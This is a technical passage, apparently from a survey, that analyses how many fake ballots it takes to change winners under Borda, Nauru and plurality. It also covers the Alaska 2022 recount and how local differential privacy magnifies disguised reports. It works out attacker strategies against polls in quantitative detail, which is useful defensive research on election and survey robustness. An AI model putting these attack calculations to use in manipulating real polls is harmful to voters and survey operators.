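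Both proofs start from a number puzzle that was already known to be hard. Given k whole numbers that add up to k(k + 1), the puzzle is to decide whether two orderings of 1, 2, ..., k can be added together, position by position, to produce those numbers. For k = 3 and the numbers 3, 4 and 5, the orderings 1, 3, 2 and 2, 1, 3 work. Davies and colleagues construct an election in which the given numbers are the most points that each of k rivals can gain without overtaking the favourite. Each of two fake ballots must give these rivals 1, 2, ..., k points in some order, so the plan works only if every rival gains exactly its limit. A successful pair of ballots therefore solves the puzzle, and a quick way to find such ballots would solve the puzzle quickly too.

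The proofs don't cover attacks on the leader. An adversary who only wants the leader to lose can back the runner-up and use the exact formula, under any positional rule and with any number of options.

Even for a lower-placed favourite, an adversary can avoid most of the difficulty by casting one extra ballot. Zuckerman, Procaccia and Rosenschein (2009), in *Algorithms for the coalitional manipulation problem*, extend the greedy procedure for a single strategic voter to a series of fake ballots. Each ballot ranks the favourite's rivals from the lowest current total to the highest. They prove that under Borda this never needs more than one ballot above the minimum, which hardly matters when an attack takes hundreds. In the example above, three greedy ballots bring A4 to 15 points but leave one rival level with it, so A4 needs a fourth ballot to win outright.

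#### What is known about Nauru

The greedy method's guarantee applies only to Borda, but Xia, Conitzer and Procaccia's *A Scheduling Approach to Coalitional Manipulation* gives a fast algorithm for every positional rule. The algorithm treats the rivals as jobs and the places on the ballot as machines that run at different speeds. It solves this scheduling problem with fractions of ballots allowed, then rounds to whole ballots. The result uses at most d − 2 more ballots than necessary, where d is the number of options, so the excess is at most six for a Nauru count with eight options.

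It is less clear whether the exact minimum is hard to find under Nauru when the number of options can grow without limit. Xia and colleagues prove hardness for one specially constructed positional rule, so some rules other than Borda are hard too. *Complexity Dichotomies for Unweighted Scoring Rules* (2016) shows that the problem is easy for every rule whose score vectors contain a fixed number of different values, however many options there are. This result covers plurality, anti-plurality and k-approval, but not Nauru, which gives every place a different value. Keller, Hassidim and Hazon, in *New Approximations for Coalitional Manipulation in Scoring Rules*, list a general test for telling hard rules from easy ones as an open problem.

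The question matters much less for a realistic number of options. Zuckerman and colleagues note that once the number of options is fixed, the problem is tractable for any rule with a quick count, which includes Nauru with eight options. The adversary only has to fill in a table of 49 whole numbers showing how often each of the seven rivals takes each of the seven lower places, instead of searching through all 5,040 ballots that put the favourite first. Davies and colleagues prove for Borda that any such table can be turned into actual ballots if each row and each column adds up to the number of fake ballots. Their proof doesn't depend on the point values, so it also works for Nauru. Standard integer optimisation software can then look for the smallest attack.

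#### Why hardness protects so little

NP-hardness describes the worst cases, which may be rare. Davies and colleagues tested three quick methods on tens of thousands of simulated Borda counts with 4 to 128 options and 4 to 128 honest votes. One of their own methods, Average Fit, picks the rival with the most room per remaining place and gives it the largest score that will fit. When voters chose their rankings at random, Average Fit found the true minimum number of fake ballots in 32,070 of 32,502 counts, or 99%. The greedy method found it in 75%. In a second set of simulations, where voters tended to copy earlier ballots, the figures were 99.7% and 76%.

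Betzler and colleagues say their proof has little bearing on practice. Its hard cases have very few fake ballots, many options, and rivals with room for exactly the points the adversary must give them. Real polls and elections usually have few options and many ballots. Betzler and colleagues also show that if the rivals have room for 50% more points than the bare minimum, two fake ballots always succeed and are easy to find.

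One reasonable objection to measuring success in extra ballots is that an adversary with a fixed number of accounts may not be able to create another. Keller and colleagues also argue that even one extra ballot is a large concession, since under Borda it can add up to d − 1 points to the favourite's margin over a rival. They therefore fix the number of fakes and try to keep the strongest rival's total as low as possible. If some arrangement of the fake ballots would let the favourite win by a large enough margin, their algorithm finds a winning arrangement with high probability. In one of their examples, the favourite starts with no points, its five rivals start with 5, 6, 6, 6 and 7, and the adversary has two Borda ballots. Their algorithm keeps every rival to 10 points, level with the favourite, while Average Fit lets one reach 12.

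These methods all assume that the adversary knows the honest totals, which a poll reveals if it publishes a running count. If the totals are secret, the adversary has to estimate them and cast some extra ballots in case the estimate is wrong. It is harder to decide how many extra ballots to cast for a lower-placed favourite than for the runner-up, because the estimate has to cover every rival that might finish ahead.

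## How close the count usually is, and which rule has the safer margin

The number of fake ballots an adversary needs is the leader's lead divided by w_1 − w_d, so a rule's safety depends on the leads its voters produce. If the voters have no preference in common, the lead is tiny compared with the number of ballots. With 10,000 honest ballots, a few dozen fakes are then usually enough under any common rule. If the voters share even a weak preference, the adversary may need hundreds or thousands.

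### When voters have nothing in common

The usual model of voters without a shared preference is impartial culture, in which each voter independently picks a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely. Every option then has the same expected score, and only chance separates the leader from the rest. The totals grow in proportion to the number of voters, n, but the gaps between them grow only in proportion to √n, because chance differences largely cancel out. With a hundred times as many voters, the typical lead is ten times as large in points but a tenth as large relative to the totals.

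Pritchard and Wilson prove that for large n, option j's total behaves like

S_j ≈ n·w̄ + √n · σ · √(d/(d − 1)) · (Z_j − Z̄)

Here w̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the numbers in the score vector. Z_1 to Z_d are independent draws from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and Z̄ is their average. n·w̄ and Z̄ are the same for every option, so they cancel when we calculate the lead.

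Pritchard and Wilson used this limit to study real voters who misreport, but it also gives the number of fake ballots. The rest of this calculation adapts their theorem to injection. Dividing the lead by w_1 − w_d gives

f ≈ √n × c × G, where c = σ · √(d/(d − 1)) / (w_1 − w_d)

G is the gap between the largest and second-largest of the d normal draws. The constant c depends only on the rule and the number of options. It is 1/√d for plurality and √(d(d + 1)/12)/(d − 1) for Borda. The table gives c for three rules and the average number of targeted fakes needed against 10,000 honest ballots, before rounding up to whole ballots.

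| Options | Average G | c: Borda | c: Nauru | c: plurality | Fakes: Borda | Fakes: Nauru | Fakes: plurality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 32 | 33 | 37 |
| 8 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 20 | 19 | 20 |
| 16 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 15 | 12 | 12 |
| 32 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 13 | 8 | 7 |

With eight options and 10,000 honest ballots, about 20 targeted fake ballots (0.2%) are enough on average to change the Borda winner. The leader is ahead by an average of 140 Borda points, while each option has about 35,000. With a million honest ballots, the average rises to about 200 fakes, which is only 0.02% of the honest ballots.

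The lead varies a lot around its average. With eight options under Borda, 16 fake ballots are enough in about half of all counts, but about one count in twenty needs more than 54. Each of the first few fakes adds roughly 4 percentage points to the chance of catching the leader, so a single fake ballot among 10,000 honest ones succeeds about 4% of the time.

*The Impact of a Coalition* (Xia, 2022) proves that this pattern is general. Under impartial culture, the chance that some group of B voters can profitably change the result by misreporting is of order B/√n, and it levels off once B reaches about √n. The result covers every positional rule with whole-number points, including Nauru once its fractions are scaled up to whole numbers. A small group is much less likely to be able to make the last-placed option win. With d options, that chance is of order (B/√n) to the power d − 1, so with four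 options, doubling a small group makes success about eight times as likely, from a very low base.

Adding options makes the count easier to attack under all three rules, partly because more options finish close to the top, which shrinks G. Under plurality and Nauru, c also falls towards zero, because most places on a long ballot earn little more than last place. Honest random ballots then barely separate the options, while a fake ballot still moves the lead by the full difference between first-place and last-place points. Borda's c never falls below 0.29, so Borda has the widest margin of the three with 16 or 32 options.

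### Misreporting and injection favour different rules

A rule that is hard for dishonest voters to manipulate may still be easy to attack with fake ballots. If first place scores 1 point and last place scores 0, as in Pritchard and Wilson, the number of fake ballots needed equals the lead in points. The smallest group of real voters who can change a Borda result by misreporting is about (d − 1)/(d − 2) times the lead, where d is the number of options. That is 50% more than the lead with four options and 17% more with eight.

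The extra factor arises because these voters' honest ballots already favor the runner-up. The most useful recruits honestly rank it just above the leader, which gives it an edge of 1/(d − 1), so lying adds only (d − 2)/(d − 1) per voter. Under plurality, the most useful recruits honestly rank a third option first and give neither front-runner any points. Each can add a full vote to the runner-up by lying, just as a fake ballot would, so the group must be about as large as the lead.

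With four options and 10,000 honest voters, this difference reverses the order of the two rules:

| Average number needed | Borda | Plurality |
|---|---|---|
| Real voters who misreport | 47 | 37 |
| Fake ballots | 32 | 37 |

Pritchard and Wilson say that one rule dominates another if, for every group size, a group of that size or smaller is no more likely to be able to change the result under the first rule than under the second. By this standard, Borda and anti-plurality both dominate plurality, whatever the number of options. No positional rule dominates Borda with three or four options, but with five or more, approving half of them (rounded down) does. The differences are small with four to six options, and with five, all the common rules perform similarly.

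Most of this ranking doesn't carry over to fake ballots. By the calculation above, plurality has a wider average margin than Borda with three to eight options and a narrower one with nine. Nauru has a wider margin than Borda with up to six options and a narrower one with seven or more.

Anti-plurality's special protection against misreporting doesn't extend to fake ballots. No rule dominates it against misreporting, because some anti-plurality results can't be changed by any group of dishonest voters. Voters who prefer the runner-up to the leader have already given the runner-up a point, so they can't raise its total by misreporting. The sum of all the totals is also fixed, so if the runner-up is below the average, some other option will always be ahead of it, however the group votes. A fake ballot avoids this problem because it adds points. It gives the runner-up one more point and the leader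 none, so anti-plurality needs as many fakes on average as plurality.

Among all positional rules scaled from 1 to 0, half-approval has the widest average margin under impartial culture, because giving 1 point to half the places and 0 to the other half produces the largest possible σ. With eight options and 10,000 voters, overturning the result takes about 31 fake votes, compared with 20 for Borda. But like 2-approval in the identical-ballots example, half-approval leaves the top two options tied when all the voters agree, so it would be a mistake to choose a rule from the impartial-culture figures alone.

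### When voters share a preference

Pritchard and Wilson themselves find impartial culture "possibly unconvincing" for elections with many candidates, since it assumes all of them are about equally popular. It also fits Nauru badly. In the five-candidate constituency described earlier, Bingham Agir would have been last on about 98 of the 488 ballots under the model, give or take 9, but voters put him last on 228.

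If the leader is truly more popular than the runner-up, each additional voter adds to the expected lead, so the lead grows in proportion to n instead of √n. The share of fake votes needed then stays about the same as the electorate grows. Xia describes the same contrast for coalitions. When the voters' average preferences leave two options exactly balanced, a coalition's chances of success peak at a size of about √n. When one option is ahead on average, success is exponentially unlikely until the coalition makes up a fixed share of the electorate.

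The Mallows model covers the range between these extremes. It starts from one shared ranking and multiplies a ballot's probability by φ for each pair of options the ballot reverses. At φ = 0 all ballots are identical, and Borda needed far fewer fakes than Nauru or plurality in that case. At φ = 1 the model is impartial culture. The next table shows the calculated average number of targeted fakes needed with eight options and 10,000 voters. Its second column gives the chance that a voter ranks the top two options of the shared ranking in that order.

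| φ | Top two in shared order | Borda | Nauru | Plurality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 920 | 1,940 | 2,510 |
| 0.8 | 56% | 440 | 510 | 480 |
| 1 | 50% | 20 | 19 | 20 |

Even with the weak agreement at φ = 0.8, an attacker needs more than twenty times as many fake votes as under impartial culture, where voters have nothing in common. With a million voters, overturning a Borda result would take about 44,000 fake votes, compared with 200 under impartial culture.

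Steeper rules, which put more of their points near the top, gain the most when voters strongly agree. At φ = 0.5, the three rules are in the same order as with identical ballots, and it takes twice as many fake votes to overturn the result under Nauru as under Borda. At φ = 0.8, Nauru's advantage over Borda shrinks to about 16%, and plurality falls slightly behind Nauru because voters now often put the best option third or fourth, and plurality gives those places the same score as last.

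#### A real election with three candidates

*An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (Fox and Bruyns, 2025) examines 421 ranked elections held in the United States from 2004 to 2023. It prints the ballots from one of them, Alaska's August 2022 special election for the House of Representatives, so that election can be recounted under each rule. About 30% of the 188,600 voters ranked only one candidate. The recount below splits the remaining points on those ballots equally between the other two candidates. Fox and Bruyns favour this method because it gives every ballot the same total number of points.

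| Rule | Winner | Runner-up | Fakes needed | Share of honest ballots | Average under impartial culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | Begich | Peltola | 12,394 | 6.6% | 184 |
| Nauru | Peltola | Begich | 4,765 | 2.5% | 191 |
| Plurality | Peltola | Palin | 16,746 | 8.9% | 212 |

The adversary would have needed between 25 and 80 times as many fake votes as the impartial culture model predicts. Nauru has by far the smallest margin, although it is neither the flattest nor the steepest of the three rules.

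The reason is that Borda and plurality elect different candidates. With first place worth 1 and last place 0, second place is worth 0 under plurality, 0.25 under Nauru and 0.5 under Borda. Begich was many voters' second choice, so he gains on Peltola as that value rises, and the two tie at about 0.32. Nauru's 0.25 is close to that point. Whenever two positional rules elect different winners, some rule between them produces a tie, and a few fake votes can change the winner under rules near that one.

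These Alaskans knew that officials would count their ballots by instant runoff, which eliminates the weakest candidate in each round, and they might have voted differently under a positional rule. Ballots from Nauru and Slovenia, where positional rules are in use, also give reason to doubt that voters rank candidates sincerely. A margin recalculated from ballots cast under another rule is therefore only a rough guide.

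### Resistance to random errors is a different property

Researchers have often tested how well a winner survives small random mistakes, and Borda often does very well in these tests. However, a rule's resistance to random mistakes has little to do with its resistance to fake ballots.

*On the Robustness of Winners* (Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2020) tested 800 synthetic elections, each with 10 candidates and 100 voters. The researchers randomly swapped neighbouring candidates on the ballots, 500 times at each level of noise, and recorded how many swaps it took for the original winner's chance of winning to fall below 50%. Under Borda, the most common threshold was 45% of all possible swaps, close to the point where the ballots no longer resemble the originals. Under plurality, the thresholds were spread much more evenly, and many winners dropped below 50% after far fewer swaps.

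Under plurality, a candidate whom many voters rank second can gain first-place votes after a few swaps, even if its original score was low. In one election, the candidate who originally finished seventh became the most likely winner after about 10% of the possible swaps. The plurality winner also has the most first-place votes to lose. By contrast, a Borda winner is about as likely to gain a point from a random swap as to lose one.

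The follow-up study *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Robustness of (Real-World) Election Winners* (Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues, 2022) compared five rules on a noise scale where 0 leaves the ballots unchanged and 1 replaces them with completely random ones. For elections that were random to begin with, the plurality winner's chance of winning fell below 50% at a noise level of about 0.2 on average, and the Borda winner's at about 0.4, so Borda withstood about twice as much noise. But the injection formula gives nearly the same number of fake ballots for both rules in elections of this size, 1.8 for Borda and 1.7 for plurality.

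The two tests disagree because one measures damage in swaps and the other in fake ballots. With 10 options, the most harmful single swap reverses the leader and the runner-up, which cuts a Borda lead by 2 points, while one targeted fake ballot cuts it by 9. Under plurality, a single swap at the top of a ballot can move one vote from the leader to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by 2, while a fake ballot cuts it by only 1. Borda limits the harm from a single swap but gives a complete ballot far more power to change the result. Random swaps also partly cancel out, as random fake ballots do.

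#### Formula 1 seasons

Boehmer and colleagues also applied their test to the Formula 1 championships from 1981 to 2018, treating each race as a ballot that ranks the drivers. The points have changed over the years but have always been weighted towards the top places, as Nauru's are. In 2007 the champion finished one point ahead of two rivals. He would have lost the title 22% of the time with an average of five random swaps across the whole season, and 5.6% of the time with one random swap.

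The points lead correlated only moderately with this kind of robustness (0.66). In 1994 the champion also won by one point, but he had won eight races, come second in two and scored nothing in the other six. Ten of the twelve swaps that could have involved him would have given his rival the title, because a driver who is already first can only move down.

By contrast, the lead predicts exactly how many fake ballots it would take to change the result. In 2014 the champion led by 42 points, and the noise had to reach 0.43 on the same scale before his chance of winning fell below 50%. But a race win was worth 25 points, so two invented races with the runner-up first and the champion out of the points would have reversed the result.

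#### Why studies of random errors disagree

Even among studies of swaps, the ranking of the rules depends on the starting election. In *On the Robustness of Preference Aggregation in Noisy Environments*, Procaccia, Rosenschein and Kaminka (2007) look for the set of ballots on which a single random swap is most likely to change the winner. With 10 options, plurality keeps its winner at least 89% of the time on its worst set of ballots, while Borda keeps its winner at most 10% of the time on its own. Borda's worst case is a perfect tie among all the options. Every swap changes two Borda scores by a point, so almost any swap breaks the tie, whereas only swaps at the top of a ballot change plurality scores. The 10% limit also applies to Nauru by the same proof, because Nauru also gives every place a different value.

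In *On Elections with Robust Winners*, Shiryaev, Yu and Elkind look for the safest possible election under each rule and count the swaps an adversary would need to unseat its winner. By that measure, Borda is extremely robust and plurality is fragile. The three researchers say that counting swaps suits errors by voters who confuse two similar options or slip when filling in the ballot, while counting whole altered ballots suits errors by a faulty recording machine. Fake ballots belong with the second type because the adversary fills in the whole ballot.

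#### Predicted ballots

*Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, by Kahng, Lee and colleagues, gives the strongest theoretical case for Borda under random errors. In virtual democracy, a program learns each person's preferences from past choices, predicts how that person would rank the options in a new case, and counts the predicted ballots. The researchers' system helps a non-profit decide which organisation should receive a food donation. It learned from about 100 comparisons per person and predicts such comparisons correctly about 90% of the time.

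Kahng and colleagues assume that each predicted ballot is a noisy copy of that person's true ranking, with errors that follow the Mallows model. They prove that if two options' true average Borda scores are far enough apart, the chance that the noise reverses their order shrinks exponentially with the number of voters. The required gap depends on the accuracy of the predictions, but not on the number of voters. They expect the proof to extend to other rules that give every place a different value, which would include Nauru.

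The paper also proves that rules based on head-to-head majorities lack this protection. Suppose slightly more than half the voters rank X first and Y second, while the others rank Y first and X last. Prediction errors often reverse X and Y on the first group's ballots, where the two are neighbours, but rarely on the second group's, where they are far apart. This can turn the majority for X into a majority for Y. Borda already puts Y ahead on the true ballots, because it counts how far down the second group ranks X.

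In simulations with 100 voters and 40 options, noise with φ up to 0.3 never reversed any pair in the Borda order. Stronger noise did, but the error rate fell quickly as the gap between the two true scores grew. The theorem's guarantee doesn't cover fake ballots, because it requires each ballot to be centred on a real person's ranking. If the leader averages 5 points more than the runner-up, it leads by 500 points in total, and 13 fake ballots that rank the runner-up first and the leader last will erase that lead, at 39 points each.

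## How privacy noise magnifies a fake ballot

Some surveys deliberately add random errors to ballots to hide voters' rankings from the aggregator. Each voter's phone or computer can randomise the ballot and send only the result. An aggregator who knows the odds used to randomise the ballots can correct for them and estimate the average scores. Google, Apple and Microsoft have collected data from users this way. But the correction gives every report, including fake ones, extra weight.

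Suppose 6,000 voters prefer X and 4,000 prefer Y. Each voter reports their true choice with 73% probability and the other option otherwise. On average, X then gets 5,462 reports and Y gets 4,538, so X's lead shrinks from 2,000 to 924. The aggregator multiplies the lead by 2.16 to restore it. This also makes a fake report for Y worth 2.16 votes, so about 925 fake reports can erase the lead, compared with 2,000 fake votes in an ordinary count.

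### The guarantee and the two attacks

The 73% comes from a standard called local differential privacy. A randomiser meets this standard at level ε if, for any two ballots A and B and any possible report t,

P(report t, given ballot A) ≤ e^ε × P(report t, given ballot B)

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. At ε = 1, a report can be at most 2.72 times as likely under one ballot as under another, which is the ratio of 73% to 27%. At ε = 0.1, the limit is 1.11 times. Wang and colleagues give 0.01 to 3 as the practical range for ε and call the randomised report a private view.

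They describe two attacks on such a system. In data amplification, the adversary adds fake ballots but can't skip the randomiser, perhaps because the official app runs it. In view disguise, the adversary writes the private view directly, for instance with a modified app. An honest view can look very different from the ballot it came from, so the aggregator can't tell from a single view whether it is fake.

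The two attacks differ greatly in strength. In the two-option vote, a fake ballot for Y that passes through the randomiser comes out as Y 73% of the time and as X 27%. After the correction, it counts as 2.16 votes for whichever option comes out, which averages exactly one vote for Y. A disguised view always counts as 2.16 votes for Y.

### Three ways to randomise a ranking

A ranking of eight options is harder to randomise than a choice between two, because eight options can be ranked in 40,320 ways. Wang and colleagues compare three unbiased methods, which means that if a voter randomised the same ballot many times with any one of them, the average of the private views would approach the true scores.

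#### Laplace noise

The simplest method adds a separate random number to each option's score. The numbers come from a Laplace distribution that is symmetric around zero with scale Δ/ε. Δ is the largest total difference between two ballots, which also bounded the total variation error earlier. Moving a score by one scale length changes the probability density of any report by a factor of at most e. Replacing one ballot with another moves the scores by at most Δ in total, or ε scale lengths, so the density changes by a factor of at most e^ε.

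For Borda with eight options, Δ is 32, so at ε = 1 the average size of the noise is 32 points, on scores that run from 0 to 7. In Wang and colleagues' example with five options, the noise turns a ballot that gives 2, 3, 4, 1 and 0 points into one that gives 26.6, −45.2, 6.3, −7.3 and −1.5.

Laplace noise has no upper limit, so any ballot could produce any number, even if extreme numbers are unlikely. An adversary can send a view that gives the runner-up a million points, and the aggregator can't rule it out. This is why Wang and colleagues list the method's maximum risk as infinite.

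#### Weighted sampling

In the next method, the voter's device reports on only one place of the ballot. It first picks the place at random, and is more likely to pick places whose points are far from the middle of the score vector. With eight options under Borda, the middle value is 4 points, so the device picks first place with probability 3/16, last place with probability 4/16 and fourth place never. This choice doesn't depend on the voter's ranking, so it reveals nothing about the ranking.

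The device then writes a row of eight bits, with a 1 for the option in that place and 0 for the others. It flips each bit with probability 1/(e^(ε/2) + 1), which is 38% at ε = 1. A different ballot would change at most two bits, and each bit uses half of the privacy budget ε.

Finally, the aggregator turns the bits back into scores. If the device picked a place above the middle, each 1 is worth 44.7 points and each 0 is worth −20.7. If it picked a place below the middle, each 1 is worth −36.7 and each 0 is worth 28.7. One ballot can't give any option a score outside this range, so the harm a fake ballot can do is limited.

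#### The additive mechanism

The additive mechanism reports only a set of k options. The chance of reporting a particular set rises linearly with the total points the ballot gives to the options in it. With k = 1 and ε = 1, the device reports the voter's first choice 18.3% of the time and the last choice 6.7% of the time, again a ratio of 2.72.

The aggregator gives the named option 56.5 points and each of the other seven −4.1. These scores add up to 28, the same total as on a real Borda ballot. The voter's first choice gets 60.6 points more when the device names it than when it doesn't, so its average score is 0.183 × 60.6 − 4.1, or 7 points.

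### Error and risk under Borda

Wang and colleagues measure the risk of a private view by its magnitude, which is the sum of the absolute values of its scores. They divide this by n to get the effect on the averages. Their formulas give the following results for Borda:

| | Laplace | Weighted sampling | Additive (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error, order of growth | d⁵/(2nε²) | d⁵/(4nε²) | d⁴/(nε²) |
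| Mean squared error, d = 8, ε = 1, n = 10,000 | 1.64 | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| Maximum risk, order of growth | no limit | d³/(nε) | d²/(nε) |
| Expected magnitude of one view, d = 8, ε = 1 | 258 | 251 | 85 |
| Maximum magnitude of one view, d = 8, ε = 1 | no limit | 357 | 85 |

An ordinary Borda ballot has a magnitude of 28. The additive mechanism's expected and maximum magnitudes are equal because every view contains the same eight numbers in a different order. In a later journal article, *Analyzing Preference Data With Local Privacy*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) give the same orders of growth for the additive mechanism.

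The original paper incorrectly states that, for Borda, the additive mechanism's bonus for being named and the largest distance between two of its views are both of order d/ε. Its own formula gives order d²/ε for both. With eight options and ε = 1, two views can differ by 121 points in total.

When there are many fake ballots, magnitude overstates the danger of data amplification, because most of that magnitude is noise in random directions. An adversary who sends 500 targeted ballots through the additive mechanism takes 3,500 points off the lead on average, the same as without privacy. The noise in those 500 views has a standard deviation of only about 660 points. Disguising 500 views instead takes about 30,300 points off the lead.

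### How far one disguised view moves the lead

For an attack on the winner, the important number is the largest gap that one view can put between the runner-up and the leader. With eight options and ε = 1, the formulas for Borda give:

- **Ordinary fake ballot:** 7 − 0 = 7 points.
- **Additive mechanism:** the adversary names the runner-up. The gap is 28 + 56/(e − 1) = 60.6 points.
- **Weighted sampling:** the adversary claims a place above the middle and sets the runner-up's bit to 1 and the leader's to 0. The gap is 16 × (√e + 1)/(√e − 1) = 65.3 points, where 16 is the sum of the distances of the eight scores from 4.
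- **Laplace noise:** the gap has no limit unless the aggregator rejects extreme scores. With a 95% cut-off, it is 7 + 2 × 32 × ln 20 = 198.7 points.

The Laplace figure of 198.7 points depends on an assumption about the leader's score. Laplace noise stays within ln 20 (about 3) scale lengths of zero 95% of the time. Wang and colleagues use this cut-off to set the runner-up's score at ln 20 × Δ + w_1, or 102.9 points, but give no score for the leader. The figure assumes that the adversary pushes the leader's score in the opposite direction, to −95.9, which fits their description of an adversary who makes the gap as large as possible. If the leader stayed at 0, the gap would be about 103 points. Their expression omits ε, which makes no difference at ε = 1.

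Even this cut-off may be stricter than an aggregator would want, because about 31% of honest views would contain at least one score outside the range from −95.9 to 102.9. The aggregator could accept more honest views by widening the range, but that would also let the adversary submit more extreme scores.

The next table compares Borda with Nauru. Dividing by w_1 − w_d expresses each gap as a number of ordinary fake ballots.

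| One fake report, d = 8, ε = 1 | Borda: points | Borda: ordinary fakes | Nauru: points | Nauru: ordinary fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ballot, no privacy | 7 | 1 | 0.875 | 1 |
| Additive (k = 1) | 60.6 | 8.7 | 5.79 | 6.6 |
| Weighted sampling | 65.3 | 9.3 | 5.92 | 6.8 |
| Laplace, 95% cut-off | 198.7 | 28.4 | 18.24 | 20.8 |

Privacy noise magnifies a fake Nauru ballot about a quarter less than a fake Borda ballot. Nauru gives nearly equal points to the lower places, so hiding how a voter ordered them takes less noise.

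For Borda, the additive mechanism's gap simplifies to

d(d − 1)/2 × (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1)

whatever the value of k. With two options this is the multiplier of 2.16 from the opening example. With eight options, the gap is 2.16 × 28 points, or 2.16 × 4 ordinary fake ballots. The factor of 4 has nothing to do with the strength of the privacy. It arises because a report that names only a few options has to stand in for a whole ballot, so it would remain even with a very large ε.

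Stronger privacy raises the gap under all three methods. Here the Laplace cut-off uses the full scale of Δ/ε:

| Borda, d = 8: points per disguised view | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 560 | 60.6 | 30.9 |
| Weighted sampling | 640 | 65.3 | 25.2 |
| Laplace, 95% cut-off | 1,924 | 198.7 | 70.9 |

At ε = 3, weighted sampling gives the adversary less power than the additive mechanism, although its mean squared error is about a quarter larger. Wang and colleagues conclude that an accurate method is usually sound, and they prove that a small error guarantees a small expected magnitude. But that guarantee doesn't cover the best view an adversary can choose, so accuracy and soundness need separate checks.

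### When the magnified reports outweigh the noise

In the earlier case of 10,000 voters with weak agreement, an average of 440 ordinary fake ballots could overturn the Borda result, which corresponds to a lead of about 3,080 points. At ε = 1, an adversary could erase that lead with about 51 disguised additive views, 48 weighted-sampling views or 16 Laplace views.

With these numbers, an adversary has only about even odds of success, because the honest views are noisy too. For two evenly matched options, the noise in 10,000 views gives the estimated lead a standard deviation of about 3,000 points under the additive mechanism, 4,500 under weighted sampling and 6,400 under Laplace. Even without an adversary, noise could easily reverse a lead of 3,080 points. An adversary who wants better odds has to send more views.

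The noise grows with the square root of the number of voters, n, while the effect of a fixed share of fake views grows with n. With 10,000 voters, about 50 disguised additive views, or 0.5% of the electorate, match one standard deviation of the noise. With a million voters, it takes about 500, or 0.05%. A larger survey is more accurate and needs more fake views to overturn a real lead, but a smaller percentage of fakes can stand out from the noise.

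### Why privacy limits liars but not fake reports

A system can hide what each ballot says and still let one false report do a lot of damage, because the privacy guarantee only compares two ballots from the same voter that both go through the honest randomiser. If a voter lies about a ranking but still uses the randomiser, the probability of any result can change by a factor of at most e^ε. For example, if an option has a 10% chance of winning when the voter is honest, the lie can raise this to at most 27% with ε = 1, and to at most 11% with ε = 0.1.

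A disguised view never goes through the randomiser, so this limit doesn't apply to it. The adversary sends the most useful view every time, while an honest voter's device sends it only slightly more often than the others. The stronger the privacy, the less an honest view depends on the ballot, and the more the aggregator has to magnify the small differences that remain.

The guarantee also doesn't compare a ballot with no ballot. Wang and colleagues contrast this with a system in which a trusted person collects the real ballots and adds noise only to the final result. The privacy guarantee in that system can cover the presence or absence of a whole ballot. If it does, an extra fake ballot can't change the probability of any result by much, and stronger privacy reduces its influence further.

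Discarding some ballots at random, as that comparison suggests, strengthens privacy in the trusted system but doesn't change the effect of fake views on the average scores. If the aggregator keeps each private view with probability one half, a disguised additive view adds an expected 30.3 points to the gap instead of 60.6, but the number of honest views also falls by half. The share of fake views needed to erase the lead therefore stays the same. The noise in the averages rises by about 41%, because fewer honest views remain to cancel it out.

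### Whether a better randomiser could avoid the problem

Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019), in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*, prove that some magnification is unavoidable. Their adversary takes over m of the n users' devices instead of adding new ones. Lying about those users' data could shift the overall distribution by about m/n, but choosing their messages directly can shift an average of yes-or-no answers by about m/(εn). This holds for every locally private system in which each user sends a single message without further exchanges.

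The proof first shows that any private randomiser for yes-or-no data is equivalent to the method in the opening example followed by further processing. All m devices are then assumed to send "yes". The resulting messages look so much like those of an honest population with more "yes" answers that no counting method can reliably tell the two apart. The result also applies to a Borda count, because each voter might hold one of two opposite rankings.

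With d possible answers, the adversary can do more damage. Cheu and colleagues consider an attack that picks half of the answers at random and favours them. A private message reveals very little about whether the true answer is in a random half, so the aggregator has to magnify the message even more. The possible shift in the estimated frequencies rises to about m√d/(εn), ignoring a logarithmic factor. With 100 possible answers and ε = 0.1, controlling around 1% of the users could be enough to make the results useless, although the theorem gives only the order of magnitude.

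Equally accurate systems can differ greatly in how easy they are to manipulate. Cheu and colleagues show that sending one randomised bit for each of the d possible answers, as weighted sampling does, allows about √d times more distortion than necessary. One of their more resistant designs assigns each user a single question at random.

For Borda, this would mean asking each voter to report, with noise, how many points they give one assigned option. With eight options and ε = 1, an average fake report would then take 15.1 points off the lead, compared with 60.6 under the additive mechanism. The noise in the lead would be about the same, and the mean squared error would rise only from 0.32 to about 0.37. However, the advantage disappears if the adversary can keep opening accounts until the system assigns them to the leader or the runner-up, because each of those accounts again takes about 60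 points off the lead. Wang and colleagues leave methods of this type out of their comparison because one report can't give an unbiased estimate of a whole ballot, but an aggregator who needs only the averages doesn't need such an estimate.

### Later work on private rankings and averages

Later studies found the same magnification in other kinds of private data. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Locally Differentially Private Range Query Protocols* (Liao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied queries that estimate how many people fall within a range, such as an age group. A fake user in its attacks had 5 to 10 times the influence of a normal one. *Robust Estimation of Sparse Numerical Vectors under Local Differential Privacy* (Zhao, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compares the largest report that different randomisers allow for a number between −1 and 1. Laplace noise again puts no limit on the report, while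 two common alternatives limit it to 2.16 and 4.08 at ε = 1. The same factors appear in the additive and weighted-sampling formulas.

Zhan and colleagues work with popularity rankings, in which each user reports one item, so their count is equivalent to plurality. In the simplest of their three systems, a user reports the true item with a higher probability than any other. The number of fake reports needed to close a gap is then the gap times (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + d − 1), where d is the number of items. At ε = 1, erasing a lead of 1,000 votes takes about 177 fake reports with eight items and about 17 with 100 items. In all three systems, stronger privacy let the same number of fake users reverse the order of more pairs of items. Fake users who went through the randomiser generally had little effect, partly because it sometimes changed their votes to items they wanted to push down.

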